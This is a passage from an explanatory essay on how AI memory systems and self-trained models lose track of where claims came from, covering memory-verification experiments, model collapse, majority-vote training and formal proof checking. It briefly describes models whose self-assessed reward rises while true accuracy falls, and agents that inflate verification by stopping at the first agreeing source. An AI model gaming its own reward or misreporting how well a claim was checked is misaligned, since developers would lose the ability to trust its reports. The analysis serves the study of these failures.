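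One unsupported memory stated that a woman called Sharon Brown was actively building a sports academy and that her friends and contacts were supporting the effort. In the conversation, she only hoped to establish the academy, and a separate passage described these people as supportive. The writer had turned a hope into a current activity and joined two facts that the conversation did not connect.

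Liu and Zhao then tested whether language models could catch such errors before the program saved the memory. Of the 391 memories with a settled judgment, the conversation supported 313 and didn't support 78. The first two columns below come from their most detailed check, which covers each relation and qualification in a memory. The other two are calculated from these with the same arithmetic as for a source's hit rate and false-alarm rate.

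| Checking model | Supported memories admitted | Unsupported memories admitted | Likelihood ratio of passing | Supported share of admitted memories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 90.7% | 76.9% | 1.2 | 83% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 93.9% | 59.0% | 1.6 | 86% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 97.4% | 88.5% | 1.1 | 82% |

With no check, 80% of the saved memories would be supported. Among memories that pass the best of these checks, the figure is still only 86%, so a developer who recorded "passed verification" as a reason for high confidence would be misled.

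A check limited to the cited passages can also reject valid memories whose citations are incomplete. Gemma admitted only 58% of such memories when it was given just the cited passages, and 95.5% when it was given more of the conversation. But the additional passages also made Gemma and Llama admit more unsupported memories.

Further experiments partly explain this. Suppose a user mentions her new job and, much later in the conversation, her move to Boston, and the memory records that she moved because of the job. The conversation contains both facts but never gives the job as the reason for the move. The models accepted 65% to 88% of such invalid combinations. When Liu and Zhao replaced the related passages with irrelevant ones, acceptance fell to 10% or less. The models seem to have treated evidence for the parts of a claim as evidence for the whole claim.

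Asking for more detail can also make a check reject valid memories. The researchers added four details to the checklist for each valid memory, all of them true, and changed nothing else. Gemma's admission rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6%, and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%, while Qwen's hardly changed. A checker that is slightly unsure of each item can end up very unsure that all of them hold. (Some systems instead question the model repeatedly before they save its answer, which tests its consistency more than its evidence.)

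On questions that depended on a memory, distorting that memory raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points compared with the correct version, and removing it raised the rate by 93 to 99.5 points. The failure rate alone doesn't show which error is worse, because an agent with no memory of Alice's access can ask somebody, while one with a false memory has no reason to.

A memory that is correct when the program first saves it may become wrong as the program rewrites it. Liu and Zhao followed memories through repeated rewriting. With Gemma, the share of memories whose timing had changed rose from 8.4% at extraction to 69.7% by the fourth round. The share in which an event's status had changed between planned, uncertain and actual rose from 15.8% to 78.1%. Both of Qwen's figures ended above 90%. Other conditions also varied between rounds, so Liu and Zhao don't attribute the whole increase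 to rewriting. But once a round removes a "probably", the program can't restore it without returning to the original conversation.

### Keeping the original words

Eywa, a memory system for agents, prevents this loss by saving the original messages before any model interprets them. Joshi (2026) calls this principle "evidence before belief" in *Eywa*. A user can delete the messages, but the program never rewrites them. The statements a model extracts from them are beliefs, which the program can correct or replace, and each links to its source message. This resembles how a truth maintenance system separates premises from conclusions, except that Eywa's fixed record contains only reports.

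Eywa accepts a belief only if its wording overlaps with the message and the person it describes appears there. Exact values such as dates and amounts must match, and the belief must keep any "not" or expression of uncertainty. In an audit, these checks rejected 11 of 132 proposed beliefs, but we can't tell from this count how many of the other 121 were wrong. A word-overlap check might also miss an invented connection like the one between Sharon Brown's friends and her academy, because most of the words appear in the conversation.

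Eywa normally gives the answering model the short beliefs, and looks up the original messages only for certain kinds of question or for an audit. If a belief omits a hedge from the original message, a person can find it later by following the link to that message, but the model may already have answered without it.

TierMem, by Zhu, Chen and colleagues, also keeps short summaries linked to a permanent log, but it adds a step that decides when to follow the links. A small language model, the router, judges whether the summaries found by a search contain enough evidence. If not, the system reads the linked pages of the log and searches further if necessary. In Zhu and colleagues' own measurements on LoCoMo, the three ways of answering compare as follows.

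| What the system reads | Correct answers | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries only | 75.5% | 1.2 |
| Summaries, then the log if the router asks for it | 85.1% | 6.8 |
| Always the log | 87.3% | 17.2 |

The paper reports that the router setup needs 54% less input text than always reading the log, or 46% less when the text the router itself reads is included. Without the links, overall accuracy fell to 83.6%. The router is the weak point, because it identified only 72% of the questions for which the summaries were inadequate. It could also approve a summary that omits a "probably" from the log, because an unqualified statement looks like a complete answer.

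After reading the log, TierMem can save what it found as a new summary with links to the supporting pages. The researchers call these findings "verified", which here means that the log supports them. They tested the effect of saving summaries by asking the same questions in three successive rounds. The number answered correctly from summaries alone, without rereading the log, rose from 819 to 1,083 out of 1,540, while overall accuracy stayed at about 85%.

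### Separate stores

Hindsight, a system from 2025, comes closest to storing facts and guesses separately. According to Joshi, it has separate stores for world facts, the agent's experiences, observations and opinions. It could store the guess about the second bridge as an opinion and the register's entry as a fact, provided that the program identified the guess as a guess when storing it.

Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, criticise how Hindsight updates its beliefs. They say it raises a belief's numerical score when new material agrees with it, and otherwise replaces the belief with the newest version without keeping a record of the old one. If this is accurate, repeating a guess could raise its score, because the copies would count as agreement. But Hindsight competes with Zhu and Wu's own system, and they report no experiment that shows a guess gaining confidence this way.

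*MEMGUARD* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) sorts memories by purpose into three stores, which hold general facts, particular events and rules for how to act. In its example, a user asks whether to take ibuprofen for a headache. The system may hold the fact that ibuprofen can cause symptoms in people with asthma, the event that a friend took it and felt better, and a rule to suggest common painkillers. If a program merges these, the friend's experience can become the claim that ibuprofen works for headaches, and the asthma warning can disappear. MemGuard therefore updates each store separately and connects related memories through explicit links.

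This would protect a medical warning from being overwritten by a memory of one friend's recovery, but it doesn't separate memories by origin. The register's date of 1931 and the agent's guess of 1934 are both statements of general fact, so both would go in the same store.

Separating memories can also lower accuracy. On a set of questions about personal memories, MemGuard's separate stores alone reduced accuracy from 76.3% to 69.7%, because the evidence for one answer was now spread across several stores. Choosing which stores to search raised it to 74.2%, and following the links between memories raised it to 79.4%.

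Ha and colleagues also tested MemGuard on HaluMem, which checks whether stored memories match the conversation. MemGuard scored 89.5% for the accuracy of its extracted memories, against 61.9% for the best competing system. But the language models used to run and judge MemGuard were different from those used for its competitors. When the researchers repeated the test on a fifth of the data with the model the competitors had used, MemGuard scored 74.5%. Despite its more accurate memories, MemGuard answered 59.5% of the questions correctly, while a competitor, MemOS, answered 67.2% correctly.

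### Agent Zero's citation rule

Agent Zero Memory records the origin of each memory, such as a document, a conversation or an inference, along with the time and a link to the evidence. The answering model can cite only items it has opened. It must support every claim in its answer with a cited item, and abstain if it can't. Zhu and Wu conclude that these rules make fabrication structurally impossible.

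An agent's guess can still become a fact in its memory under a rule that each claim must cite an item that the agent has opened and that supports the claim. Software can enforce the first condition by listing the opened items and rejecting any other citation. Whether an item supports a claim depends on meaning, and the experiments by Liu and Zhao show how often language models misjudge this. The rule also allows an agent to cite any item in memory, including an inference. If the agent had guessed that "The second bridge opened in 1934" and saved that as a note, it could later open the note and cite it without breaking the rule. To prevent this, the rule would have to require that the evidence link lead back to something other than the agent's output.

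When a task ends, Agent Zero also summarises what the agent learned and moves the useful parts into lasting memory, which other agents in the organisation can share. The origin label "inference" is the main protection against a guess spreading as a fact, but it works only if the answering model uses it. Each answer comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1, but Zhu and Wu leave turning these scores into meaningful probabilities to future work.

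### Do the benchmarks test any of this?

All these systems score high on tests of long-term memory. The table gives their LoCoMo results and the evidence about the mechanism meant to keep facts and guesses apart in each. The developers measured the scores themselves, except for Hindsight's, which comes from Zhu and Wu's list of published results.

| System | Mechanism | LoCoMo score | Evidence about the mechanism itself |
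|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | Stores for facts, experiences, observations and opinions | 89.6% | None in the accounts by Joshi or by Zhu and Wu |
| Eywa | Permanent messages under revisable beliefs | 90.2% | Checks rejected 11 of 132 proposed beliefs |
| Agent Zero | Cite opened items or abstain | 93.6% | None; the experiments varied the answering model and the search method |
| TierMem | Summaries linked to a permanent log | 85.1% | Links raised accuracy by 1.5 points |
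| MemGuard | Stores for facts, events and rules | 75.5% | Separation alone lowered accuracy; the full design raised it |

The scores can't be used to rank the systems, because the tests used different language models, judges and sets of questions. LoCoMo has 1,986 questions, including 446 that can't be answered from the conversation, where the right response is to abstain. The results for Eywa, Agent Zero and TierMem cover only the other 1,540. MemGuard's average includes the unanswerable questions. MemGuard correctly abstained on 89.5% of them, compared with 68.8% for A-Mem, the only competitor that Ha and colleagues tested on them.

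LongMemEval, the other common benchmark, has 500 questions. Agent Zero scored 95.6% on it and Eywa 88.2%. Some questions require the latest version of a changed fact or an admission that nobody ever stated the answer, so the benchmark penalises some outdated and invented memories. But a system can do very well on both benchmarks by recalling what people said, without distinguishing what a user knew from what she suspected or what the agent guessed.

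In *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that none of the 26 benchmarks and datasets they surveyed fully tests the path from a source through an agent's steps to its final claim. They chose the works by following citations from fifteen starting points, so they may have missed some. They also distinguish what influenced a decision from what supports it, since a false memory can cause an action without being evidence for anything. A log that an agent read a note before acting would show only that the note influenced the action.

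A direct test could put the same claim into several conversations, once as an entry the agent looked up, once as a user's suspicion and once as the agent's own guess. After several rounds of memory consolidation, the tester would ask the agent for the claim, its source and how confident it is that the claim is true. A system that recalls claims well but doesn't track where they came from would give the same answer in all three cases.

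## What happens when a model is trained on its own output?

A guess in an agent's memory can mislead the agent only when a search retrieves it. If a developer trains a new model on the agent's notes, the guess enters the model's weights. It can then affect any answer, and nobody can delete it as a separate entry.

Developers also deliberately train models on generated text because it costs less than collecting new data. Whether this helps or harms a model depends on the target the training program sets for each generated claim and on how much information comes from outside the model.

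### Three ways to set the target

Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.7 that the first bridge closed in 1962 and 0.3 that it stayed open. Training moves an answer's probability p towards its target t, with a gradient of p − t. Without outside evidence about the closure, the target has to come from the model.

A developer could set t to the model's own probability, 0.7. The gradient is then 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, so training changes nothing. This is the right result, since the model's own output gives it no evidence about the bridge.

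The developer could instead round up by giving the model's likelier answer a target of 1. The gradient is then −0.3, so the probability rises. The table assumes that each pass increases the answer's lead in logits over the alternative by t − p.

| Passes | Target copied from the model | Target rounded up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
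| 5 | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.99 |

Nobody has learned anything about the bridge during those hundred passes.

The developer could also sample the targets, for example by drawing ten answers from the model and training it until its probability for "closed" equals the share of those answers that were "closed". The expected share is 0.7, so on average nothing changes. But if she repeats this, the probability might go from 0.7 to 0.6, then to 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Once it reaches 1, every later sample will be "closed", so the probability can never fall again. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) shows that such a process must end on a single answer, and that each answer's chance of being the last one left equals its original probability. Here the model has a 70% chance of becoming certain that the bridge closed and a 30% chance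 of becoming certain that it didn't.

Now suppose a model gives each of 1,000 unrelated claims a probability of 0.7, and 700 of them are true. Rounding up makes the model nearly certain of all 1,000, including the 300 false ones. Sampling makes it certain that about 700 are true and about 300 are false, but which claims it accepts is unrelated to which are true. Only about 490 of the claims it accepts are true, and only about 90 of those it rejects are false. It therefore judges about 580 claims correctly, compared with 700 if it had accepted them all.

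### Pseudo-labels and majority votes

Pseudo-labelling is an established technique that treats a model's probable predictions as certain. *How To Overcome Confirmation Bias in Semi-Supervised Image Classification By Active Learning* (2023) describes the usual procedure. A developer trains a model on a small set of labelled images, has it predict labels for a much larger unlabelled set, and adds its most confident predictions to the training data for the next round.

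If a model's own predictions have an average credence of 0.97 and are calibrated, 30 in every thousand are wrong. Training on them treats those 30 errors as certain, which makes the next model more confident in them and more likely to select them again. Researchers call this confirmation bias. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) found in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* that a simple version of pseudo-labelling overfits to its own wrong labels. They reduced the problem by training on blends of images and by including a minimum number of images with true labels in every batch.

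The bias gets worse with fewer true labels, according to *Active Self-Semi-Supervised Learning for Few Labeled Samples* (2022). Models seem to pick up most of their wrong labels early in training, so better labels help most at that stage.

Language models can have the same problem in reinforcement learning, where a program scores a model's answers and makes the high-scoring ones more probable. If there is no answer key, the program can sample several answers to each question and reward the most common one. For the claim at 0.7, a vote among nine samples favours "closed" about 90% of the time. Voting therefore makes the model more likely to give its majority answer, which helps if that answer is right and hurts if it is wrong.

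In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained on majority votes improved at first and then rapidly got worse. The votes had been getting steadily less accurate before the sharp decline. Performance stabilised when the researchers hid the wrong votes from the training program, which suggests those votes were the main cause of the decline.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) describes models whose self-assessed reward keeps rising while their true accuracy falls, so a developer who watches only the reward could miss the failure. In extreme cases, a model gives the same answer to every problem and earns the highest possible reward because it always agrees with itself. The danger grows with the number of training problems, and *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) likewise reports that small datasets prevent collapse.

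### False statements in rewarded reasoning

A correct answer key doesn't fully solve the problem if it covers only the model's final answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) examines models that reason at length before they answer. In the paper's example, a model claims in its reasoning that Mount Everest is in Arizona and is 3,000 metres tall, then retracts both claims and correctly answers "Mount Everest". The scoring program checks only that answer, so training makes the whole text more probable, including the false claims.

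The researchers trained six open models in this way on two sets of questions, one about articles and books the models had studied in an earlier stage of training and the other about general trivia. For each question, the model wrote eight answers with reasoning. The researchers chose one with a correct final answer and used another language model to find a false statement in its reasoning. Between 25% and 55% of the sentences contained false statements, depending on the model and the questions.

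Atmakuru and Goyal tested whether a model had learned a false statement by turning the statement into a multiple-choice question, such as "Where is Mount Everest?" One option was the falsehood (here, Arizona), and the other three were plausible alternatives. They asked the question of versions of the model saved at intervals during training, and compared how often the model chose the falsehood before and after training on it.

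This rate rose by 4.83 percentage points on average. For falsehoods from questions that the models never trained on, it rose by only 0.17 points, so a general change in the models can't explain the result. The models generally became no more likely, and often less likely, to choose falsehoods from reasoning that had led to a wrong final answer, which is further evidence that the reward caused the increase.

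Retracting a claim gave almost no protection. On the trivia questions, the rate rose by about 3.8 points for retracted falsehoods and 3.9 points for the others, and the difference was not statistically significant for any of the six models. The automatic retraction labels were only about 90% accurate, which would make a real difference look smaller, but the gap is still only about 0.1 points after correcting for this.

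The gradient suggests an explanation, because training on a rewarded text is similar to giving each of its words a target of 1. After "Mount Everest is in", the target is "Arizona", even if the next sentence retracts the claim. The model separately learns to write the retraction after the false claim. A truth maintenance system would mark the retracted claim as "out", whereas this training reinforces both sentences.

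The models also became less likely to abstain. When the researchers replaced one option with "None of the above", the models correctly chose it less often after training on the falsehood, by an average of 7.23 percentage points. This rate barely changed for falsehoods from questions outside the training set.

Falsehoods from harder questions tended to have the largest effect. The training method compares each answer's score with the other scores for the same question, so it reinforces a rare success more strongly. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a single right answer out of eight is reinforced seven times as strongly as each of seven right answers out of eight. The reasoning behind a lucky answer may contain more false statements, and training reinforces those statements most strongly.

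The effect was also hard to remove. Penalizing the model for moving away from its starting point lowered the average increase by only 0.52 points, and the models generally retained the falsehoods through a second pass over the training questions.

The multiple-choice test doesn't measure how often a model would state a falsehood in a free answer. On the questions about articles and books, the models chose the falsehood 61% to 80% of the time even before training on it, while random guessing would give 25%. In the examples the researchers checked from this set, the truth was never among the options. A model answering freely might give the true answer or admit that it doesn't know. Atmakuru and Goyal acknowledge this, so they rely on the change in the score rather than its level.

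Two further checks support their result. After training on the falsehood, the models assigned its wording a much higher probability when given the original question. In 39 of 200 trivia questions they examined, the truth was also one of the options. Over one pass of training, the models' choices of the truth in these 39 fell from 27 to 15, while their choices of the falsehood rose from 8 to 14. The sample is small, but it shows that some falsehoods were displacing facts the models had previously recognised.

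### Model collapse

Repeated training on generated data can also destroy information even when no false claim is rewarded. The simplest example uses a Gaussian, or bell curve, which is fully described by its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Suppose a developer fits a Gaussian to n real measurements, draws n samples from it, fits a new Gaussian to those samples alone, and then repeats the sampling and fitting with each new Gaussian.

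Maximum likelihood, a standard way to fit a model, chooses the mean and variance that make the samples most probable. If μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the curve that produced the samples x₁ to xₙ, and x̄ is the samples' average, the new variance is:

(1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)² = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − μ)² − (x̄ − μ)²

On average, the first term on the right is σ² and the second is σ²/n. The expected variance therefore shrinks by a factor of 1 − 1/n each generation, because the samples lie closer to their own average than to the true mean. With n = 100, the expected variance after 100 generations is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37% of the original. In a typical run, only about 14% remains, and a few runs with unusually high variance pull up the average.

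The mean also drifts. Its expected squared error grows by σ²/n in the first generation and by slightly less in each later one, for a total of σ². The model ends up assigning all its probability to a single value, which is typically as far from the true mean as one random measurement would be, so nearly all the benefit of the other 99 measurements is lost.

Correcting the bias by dividing by n − 1 instead of n keeps the expected variance constant, but the variance in almost every run still goes to zero. For example, if each generation multiplies the variance by 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the average factor is 1, but one increase and one decrease together leave only 0.75 of the original variance. Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance also goes to zero in the Gaussian case with the corrected formula.

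"The Curse of Recursion" introduced the term "model collapse" for the degradation that occurs when models are trained on generated data. It distinguished an early stage, when a model loses rare events, from a late stage, when its output has little variety and hardly resembles the original data. A fact that appears in one text in a thousand has a 37% chance of being absent from the next thousand samples. If it is absent and the next model trains only on those samples, that model cannot recover the fact.

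Common facts last much longer than rare ones. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) found that, in simple models, the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to the number of times it appeared in the original text. Facts mentioned only once are therefore forgotten first, and Kalai and colleagues expect models to get these facts wrong most often even before they train on their own output.

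Shumailov and colleagues trained successive generations of a language model with 125 million weights, each on text from the one before. Performance got worse when they kept none of the original data, but only slightly worse when they kept 10% of it in each generation. Later generations lost variety, writing more of the text to which the first model assigned high probability. They also accumulated new errors, writing some text that the first model would probably never have produced.

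### What happens if the real data stay

In most of these examples, each generation's output replaces the previous training data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues argue that in practice, generated text is more likely to be added to existing text. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories. Errors increased when each generation's stories replaced the old ones, but stayed level or fell when they added the new stories to all the earlier ones.

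GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated the original stories, so "real" data in such experiments means data from outside the loop, which could still contain another model's mistakes.

A simple linear model shows why keeping the old data helps. If each generation's data replaces the previous data, every generation adds about the same amount of squared error, so after 100 generations the total is about 100 times the first generation's error. If the data accumulates instead, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the data in generation i, so its sampling error adds only about 1/i² as much. The total is then about the first generation's error multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, a sum that never exceeds about 1.64.

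A larger dataset alone doesn't have the same effect. If each generation replaces all the old data but produces as much text as the accumulated dataset would hold, the total error grows as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no limit. The error still grows much more slowly than under ordinary replacement, reaching about 5.2 after 100 generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) recommends increasing the number of samples fast enough to keep the total error bounded, but this requires more and more computation.

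Accumulation can limit the damage without preventing it. A limit of 1.64 still allows 64% more squared error than the first model had. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that accumulation can leave a worse final model than training on real data alone. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with images of faces, accumulation greatly slowed the damage but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses disappeared.

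The protection also depends on the kind of model. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that under standard smoothness assumptions, a model can stay close to the truth even as real data become a vanishing share of an accumulating dataset, provided each generation contains enough samples. They also construct models that break these assumptions, for which the second generation may be badly wrong even though the first is excellent and the original data are still there. Accumulation alone therefore can't guarantee safety. These examples are less worrying for language models, because Barzilai and Shamir think neural networks mostly satisfy the assumptions, at least approximately.

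Some results appear to contradict this, but they come from different setups. Seddik, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?*, estimate a maximum share of generated data below which a model can avoid collapse, but they mix real data with the latest model's output instead of accumulating all the earlier data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving, but the proof covers a single round of training with data from a flawed source and concerns whether adding more data continues to help. Researchers also use "collapse" for several different failures, so a model can collapse by one paper's definition but not by another's.

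*From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) studied simple models that assign probabilities to a fixed set of outcomes. Repeated training could improve their estimates if it included enough new information from the true source. Without any, the estimates only got worse.

Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, study Gaussian estimation when real and generated samples accumulate together without labels. They show that the estimates converge on the truth if and only if a sum over training rounds grows without limit. Each round adds the real share of the new batch multiplied by that batch's share of the whole dataset.

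If all batches are the same size, the batch added in round t makes up about 1/t of the data so far. If 5% of each batch is real, the real data added in each round, as a share of all data so far, sums to about 0.05 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …). This sum grows without limit, so the estimates eventually become accurate. If the real share of each batch also falls as 1/t, the sum stays finite and the estimates never become accurate.

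Convergence can be very slow. Turgeman and Tirer prove that the mean converges at the best possible rate if less than half of each batch is generated, and more slowly if more than half is. When 95% of each batch is generated, their model implies that halving the squared error requires multiplying the number of rounds by about a thousand. If provenance labels let the developer discard the generated samples, the number of rounds would only have to double. So even where collapse isn't a danger, knowing which text a model wrote can greatly reduce the data needed.

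### Filtering and outside signals

Developers often filter generated text before training on it. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied filtering by a verifier, either a person or another model, that accepts or rejects each example. They prove for a simple linear model that filtering can reduce error at first, even if the verifier is slightly biased, because it removes some random variation. Over many rounds of training, however, the model converges on whatever the verifier treats as correct.

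Suppose a bridge opened in 1931, a model's estimate is 1934, and the verifier's estimate is 1930. If each round removes a fifth of the gap between the model and the verifier, the model's estimate falls to about 1931.05 after six rounds. If the developer stopped there, the filter would look excellent, but further rounds would move the estimate past the correct year and towards the verifier's mistaken 1930. A stricter filter would change how quickly this happened, but the estimate would still approach 1930.

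Yi and colleagues trained a small image generator on 500 real handwritten digits, then repeatedly retrained it on its own output. Without filtering, the images became much worse over 40 rounds. In other runs, a second program, trained on up to 60,000 real digits, selected the most realistic 10% of the output for the next round. With the best filter, the images improved, reaching a score of 21.17 on a quality measure where lower is better. Filters trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, and some eventually made the generator worse.

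They also trained a language model to summarise news articles. The filter compared the model's summaries with reference summaries and kept the ones that shared the most words with them. Performance rose for several rounds and then levelled off, while training on unfiltered summaries brought no meaningful gain.

*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites research showing that biased selection can speed up collapse, so a bad filter can be worse than none. For example, a filter that kept only typical-looking bridge records would remove the unusual ones sooner than random sampling would.

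In the successful experiments, the model produced part of the training data, but something else supplied new information.

| Study | What the model produced | Outside signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arazo and colleagues | Labels for images | Real images, some with true labels | Better results than a rival method |
| Atmakuru and Goyal | Reasoning and answers | An answer key | Test accuracy rose 8.9 points on articles and books, and 3.2 on trivia |
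| Yi and colleagues | Images of digits | A filter trained on real images | Quality improved, then levelled off |
| Yi and colleagues | News summaries | Reference summaries | Quality improved, then levelled off |

Atmakuru and Goyal's models thus became more accurate on new questions while also learning false statements from their own reasoning. The answer key gave them information about the final answers, but none about Arizona.

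The early gains from majority voting are the main exception, because the vote adds no outside information about the answer. They occur because a model's first answer isn't always the one it would give most often over several attempts. Training on the majority answer can make the two match, much as a calculation can reveal something its data already imply. It can't correct the model where the majority answer is wrong.

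Filtering generated data with an outside signal can also give worse results than training on real data. Yi and colleagues trained an image generator directly on all 60,000 real digits, and it scored 17.56 (lower is better), compared with 21.17 for generating, filtering and retraining. If a developer already has real examples, it may be simpler to train on them. Filtering has a clearer advantage when real examples are scarce but generated ones are easy to check.

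## When can a generated claim be accepted as a verified fact?

The answer key in Atmakuru and Goyal's experiments made the models more accurate because it came from outside them. Similarly, when a system checks a claim before storing it as an accepted fact, the check adds evidence to the extent that its errors are independent of the errors that produced the claim.

The strength of a check is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a true claim is to pass than a false claim from the model being checked. If the check repeats a share s of the model's mistakes, a false claim passes with a probability of at least s, so the ratio can't exceed 1/s. A check that repeats half of the model's mistakes therefore has a ratio of at most 2, however well it catches mistakes from other sources. Passing it would raise the credence in the guess that the second bridge opened in 1934 from 0.15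 to at most 0.26, while passing a check with a ratio of 200 would raise it to 0.97.

### Proofs and programs

A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from stated axioms by fixed rules. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small core program called the kernel checks proofs. An invalid argument can be persuasive enough to mislead a human reader or another language model, but persuasiveness has no effect on the kernel. Acceptance by the kernel is therefore very strong evidence that the formal statement follows from the axioms.

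People usually want to store a claim written in ordinary mathematical language, and the kernel can't check that the formal statement matches it. Translation errors are easy to make. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 in the natural numbers gives 0, as does dividing any number by zero, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning. A definition with contradictory conditions is worse, because no object satisfies it, so any statement about all such objects is trivially true. If one model writes both the proof and the formal statement, a single misunderstanding of the problem can affect both.

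Some formal proofs assume results from the literature or rely on compiled code that the kernel doesn't check. The record of such a proof should list those results and that code.

A recent OpenAI release shows the difference that formal checking makes. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems. The release includes Lean versions of many of the proofs, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) put the share of results with a complete Lean certificate at 42% in *On mass-produced math*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave about the same figure in late November.

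Four days after the release, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems, according to Leech and colleagues. Checking this is much easier for some results than for others. For example, one 199-page paper contains a claimed proof that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses the definition of the function from Lean's main mathematics library. A mathematician can compare this statement with the intended claim and rely on Lean's kernel to check the proof.

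People have to check results that have no certificate, and these results can also depend on one another. A 62-page paper in the release is about whether an algorithm can decide if any given polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. Leech and colleagues point out that its proof relies on two other new, unconfirmed results from the same release. If each of the three proofs independently had a 0.9 probability of being right, the probability of all three being right would be about 0.73.

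Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised another fourteen. These seventeen are 2.4% of the release, but that figure covers only the problems found by then, and most of the manuscripts had had few readers. Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says that OpenAI attributed the discovery to an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts.

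The number of problems a model failed to solve matters for judging the proofs it produced. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. If it produced a convincing but wrong proof for just 1% of those it couldn't solve, about 37 of the 372 results, or one in ten, would be wrong. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. He expects most of the proofs to be correct or fixable, but worries about the ones without Lean verification.

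Even a perfect certificate doesn't show that a result is new or important, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out. Scientific American found that the key step in one result by OpenAI's Astra model combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty of the October manuscripts in his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he thought only seven were relevant, and only one had a formal verification.

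The same article quotes Alex Townsend of Cornell University, who thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. The company had been stricter in August. Each of the ten results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* came with a formal proof that a machine could recheck, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026). The October release is useful to mathematicians as a collection of candidates, but a knowledge base that stored all 372 results as theorems would accept more than half of them without a formal check.

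Another approach is to choose problems whose solutions a program can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collects unsolved problems of this kind because AI systems can't yet evaluate advanced written mathematics reliably. The approach works well when the answer is an object, such as a graph with certain properties, that is hard to find but easy to test.

Running a program is a similar check. Suppose a model claims that 212 bridges in the register opened before 1935, then writes a program to count the entries with a year below 1935, and the program returns 212. This establishes how many entries met the condition. The claim about the bridges could still be wrong if the register uses 0 for unknown years, because the program would count those bridges too.

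Comparing a program with a second one doesn't necessarily reveal its errors. In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification. In a million test cases, programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent. Shared errors are likely to be a bigger problem when one model writes both a program and its tests than when separate students write programs, because one misreading of the task can end up in both the program and the tests.

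### Measurements and sources

A measurement brings in new information about the world. Suppose an inspector photographs a builder's plate on the second bridge, and it reads 1934. The plate could be wrong, but its maker knew nothing about the model's guess, and a wrong plate could show any of dozens of years. A likelihood ratio of 200 in favor of 1934 would therefore be reasonable.

The check can still fail if the model reads the photograph itself. If the last digit is blurred and the model's context contains a guess ending in 4, the guess may bias it toward reading a 4. A separate program that hasn't seen the guess should read the plate.

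An agent can check a claim by looking it up in a source, but it can bias the result by choosing when to stop. Suppose the claim gives the year 1934, and any given website has a 5% chance of listing that year if it is wrong. If the agent searches up to ten independent sites and stops at the first that agrees, it has a 40% chance of finding support for a wrong year. Finding support is then at most 2.5 times as likely if the year is right as if it is wrong, compared with up to 20 times for one site chosen in advance. So the agent's log needs to include the searches that found no support.

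The source may also not be independent of the model. If the model learned the third bridge's opening year from the careless blog, checking the blog will confirm the year whether or not it is correct. The lookup still has some value because it identifies the source, so the system can apply the blog's ratio of 10, but only once.

A source can also have got its claim from the system that is now checking it. Wikipedia had this problem before language models did. In 2008 an American student, Dylan Breves, added a made-up nickname for the coati, "Brazilian aardvark", to its Wikipedia article. British newspapers and a university press book later used the name. Eric Randall reported in the *New Yorker* in 2014 that Wikipedia's article had come to cite one of those newspapers as evidence for the nickname. An editor who checked the citation would have found a real article in a national newspaper that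 made the same claim.

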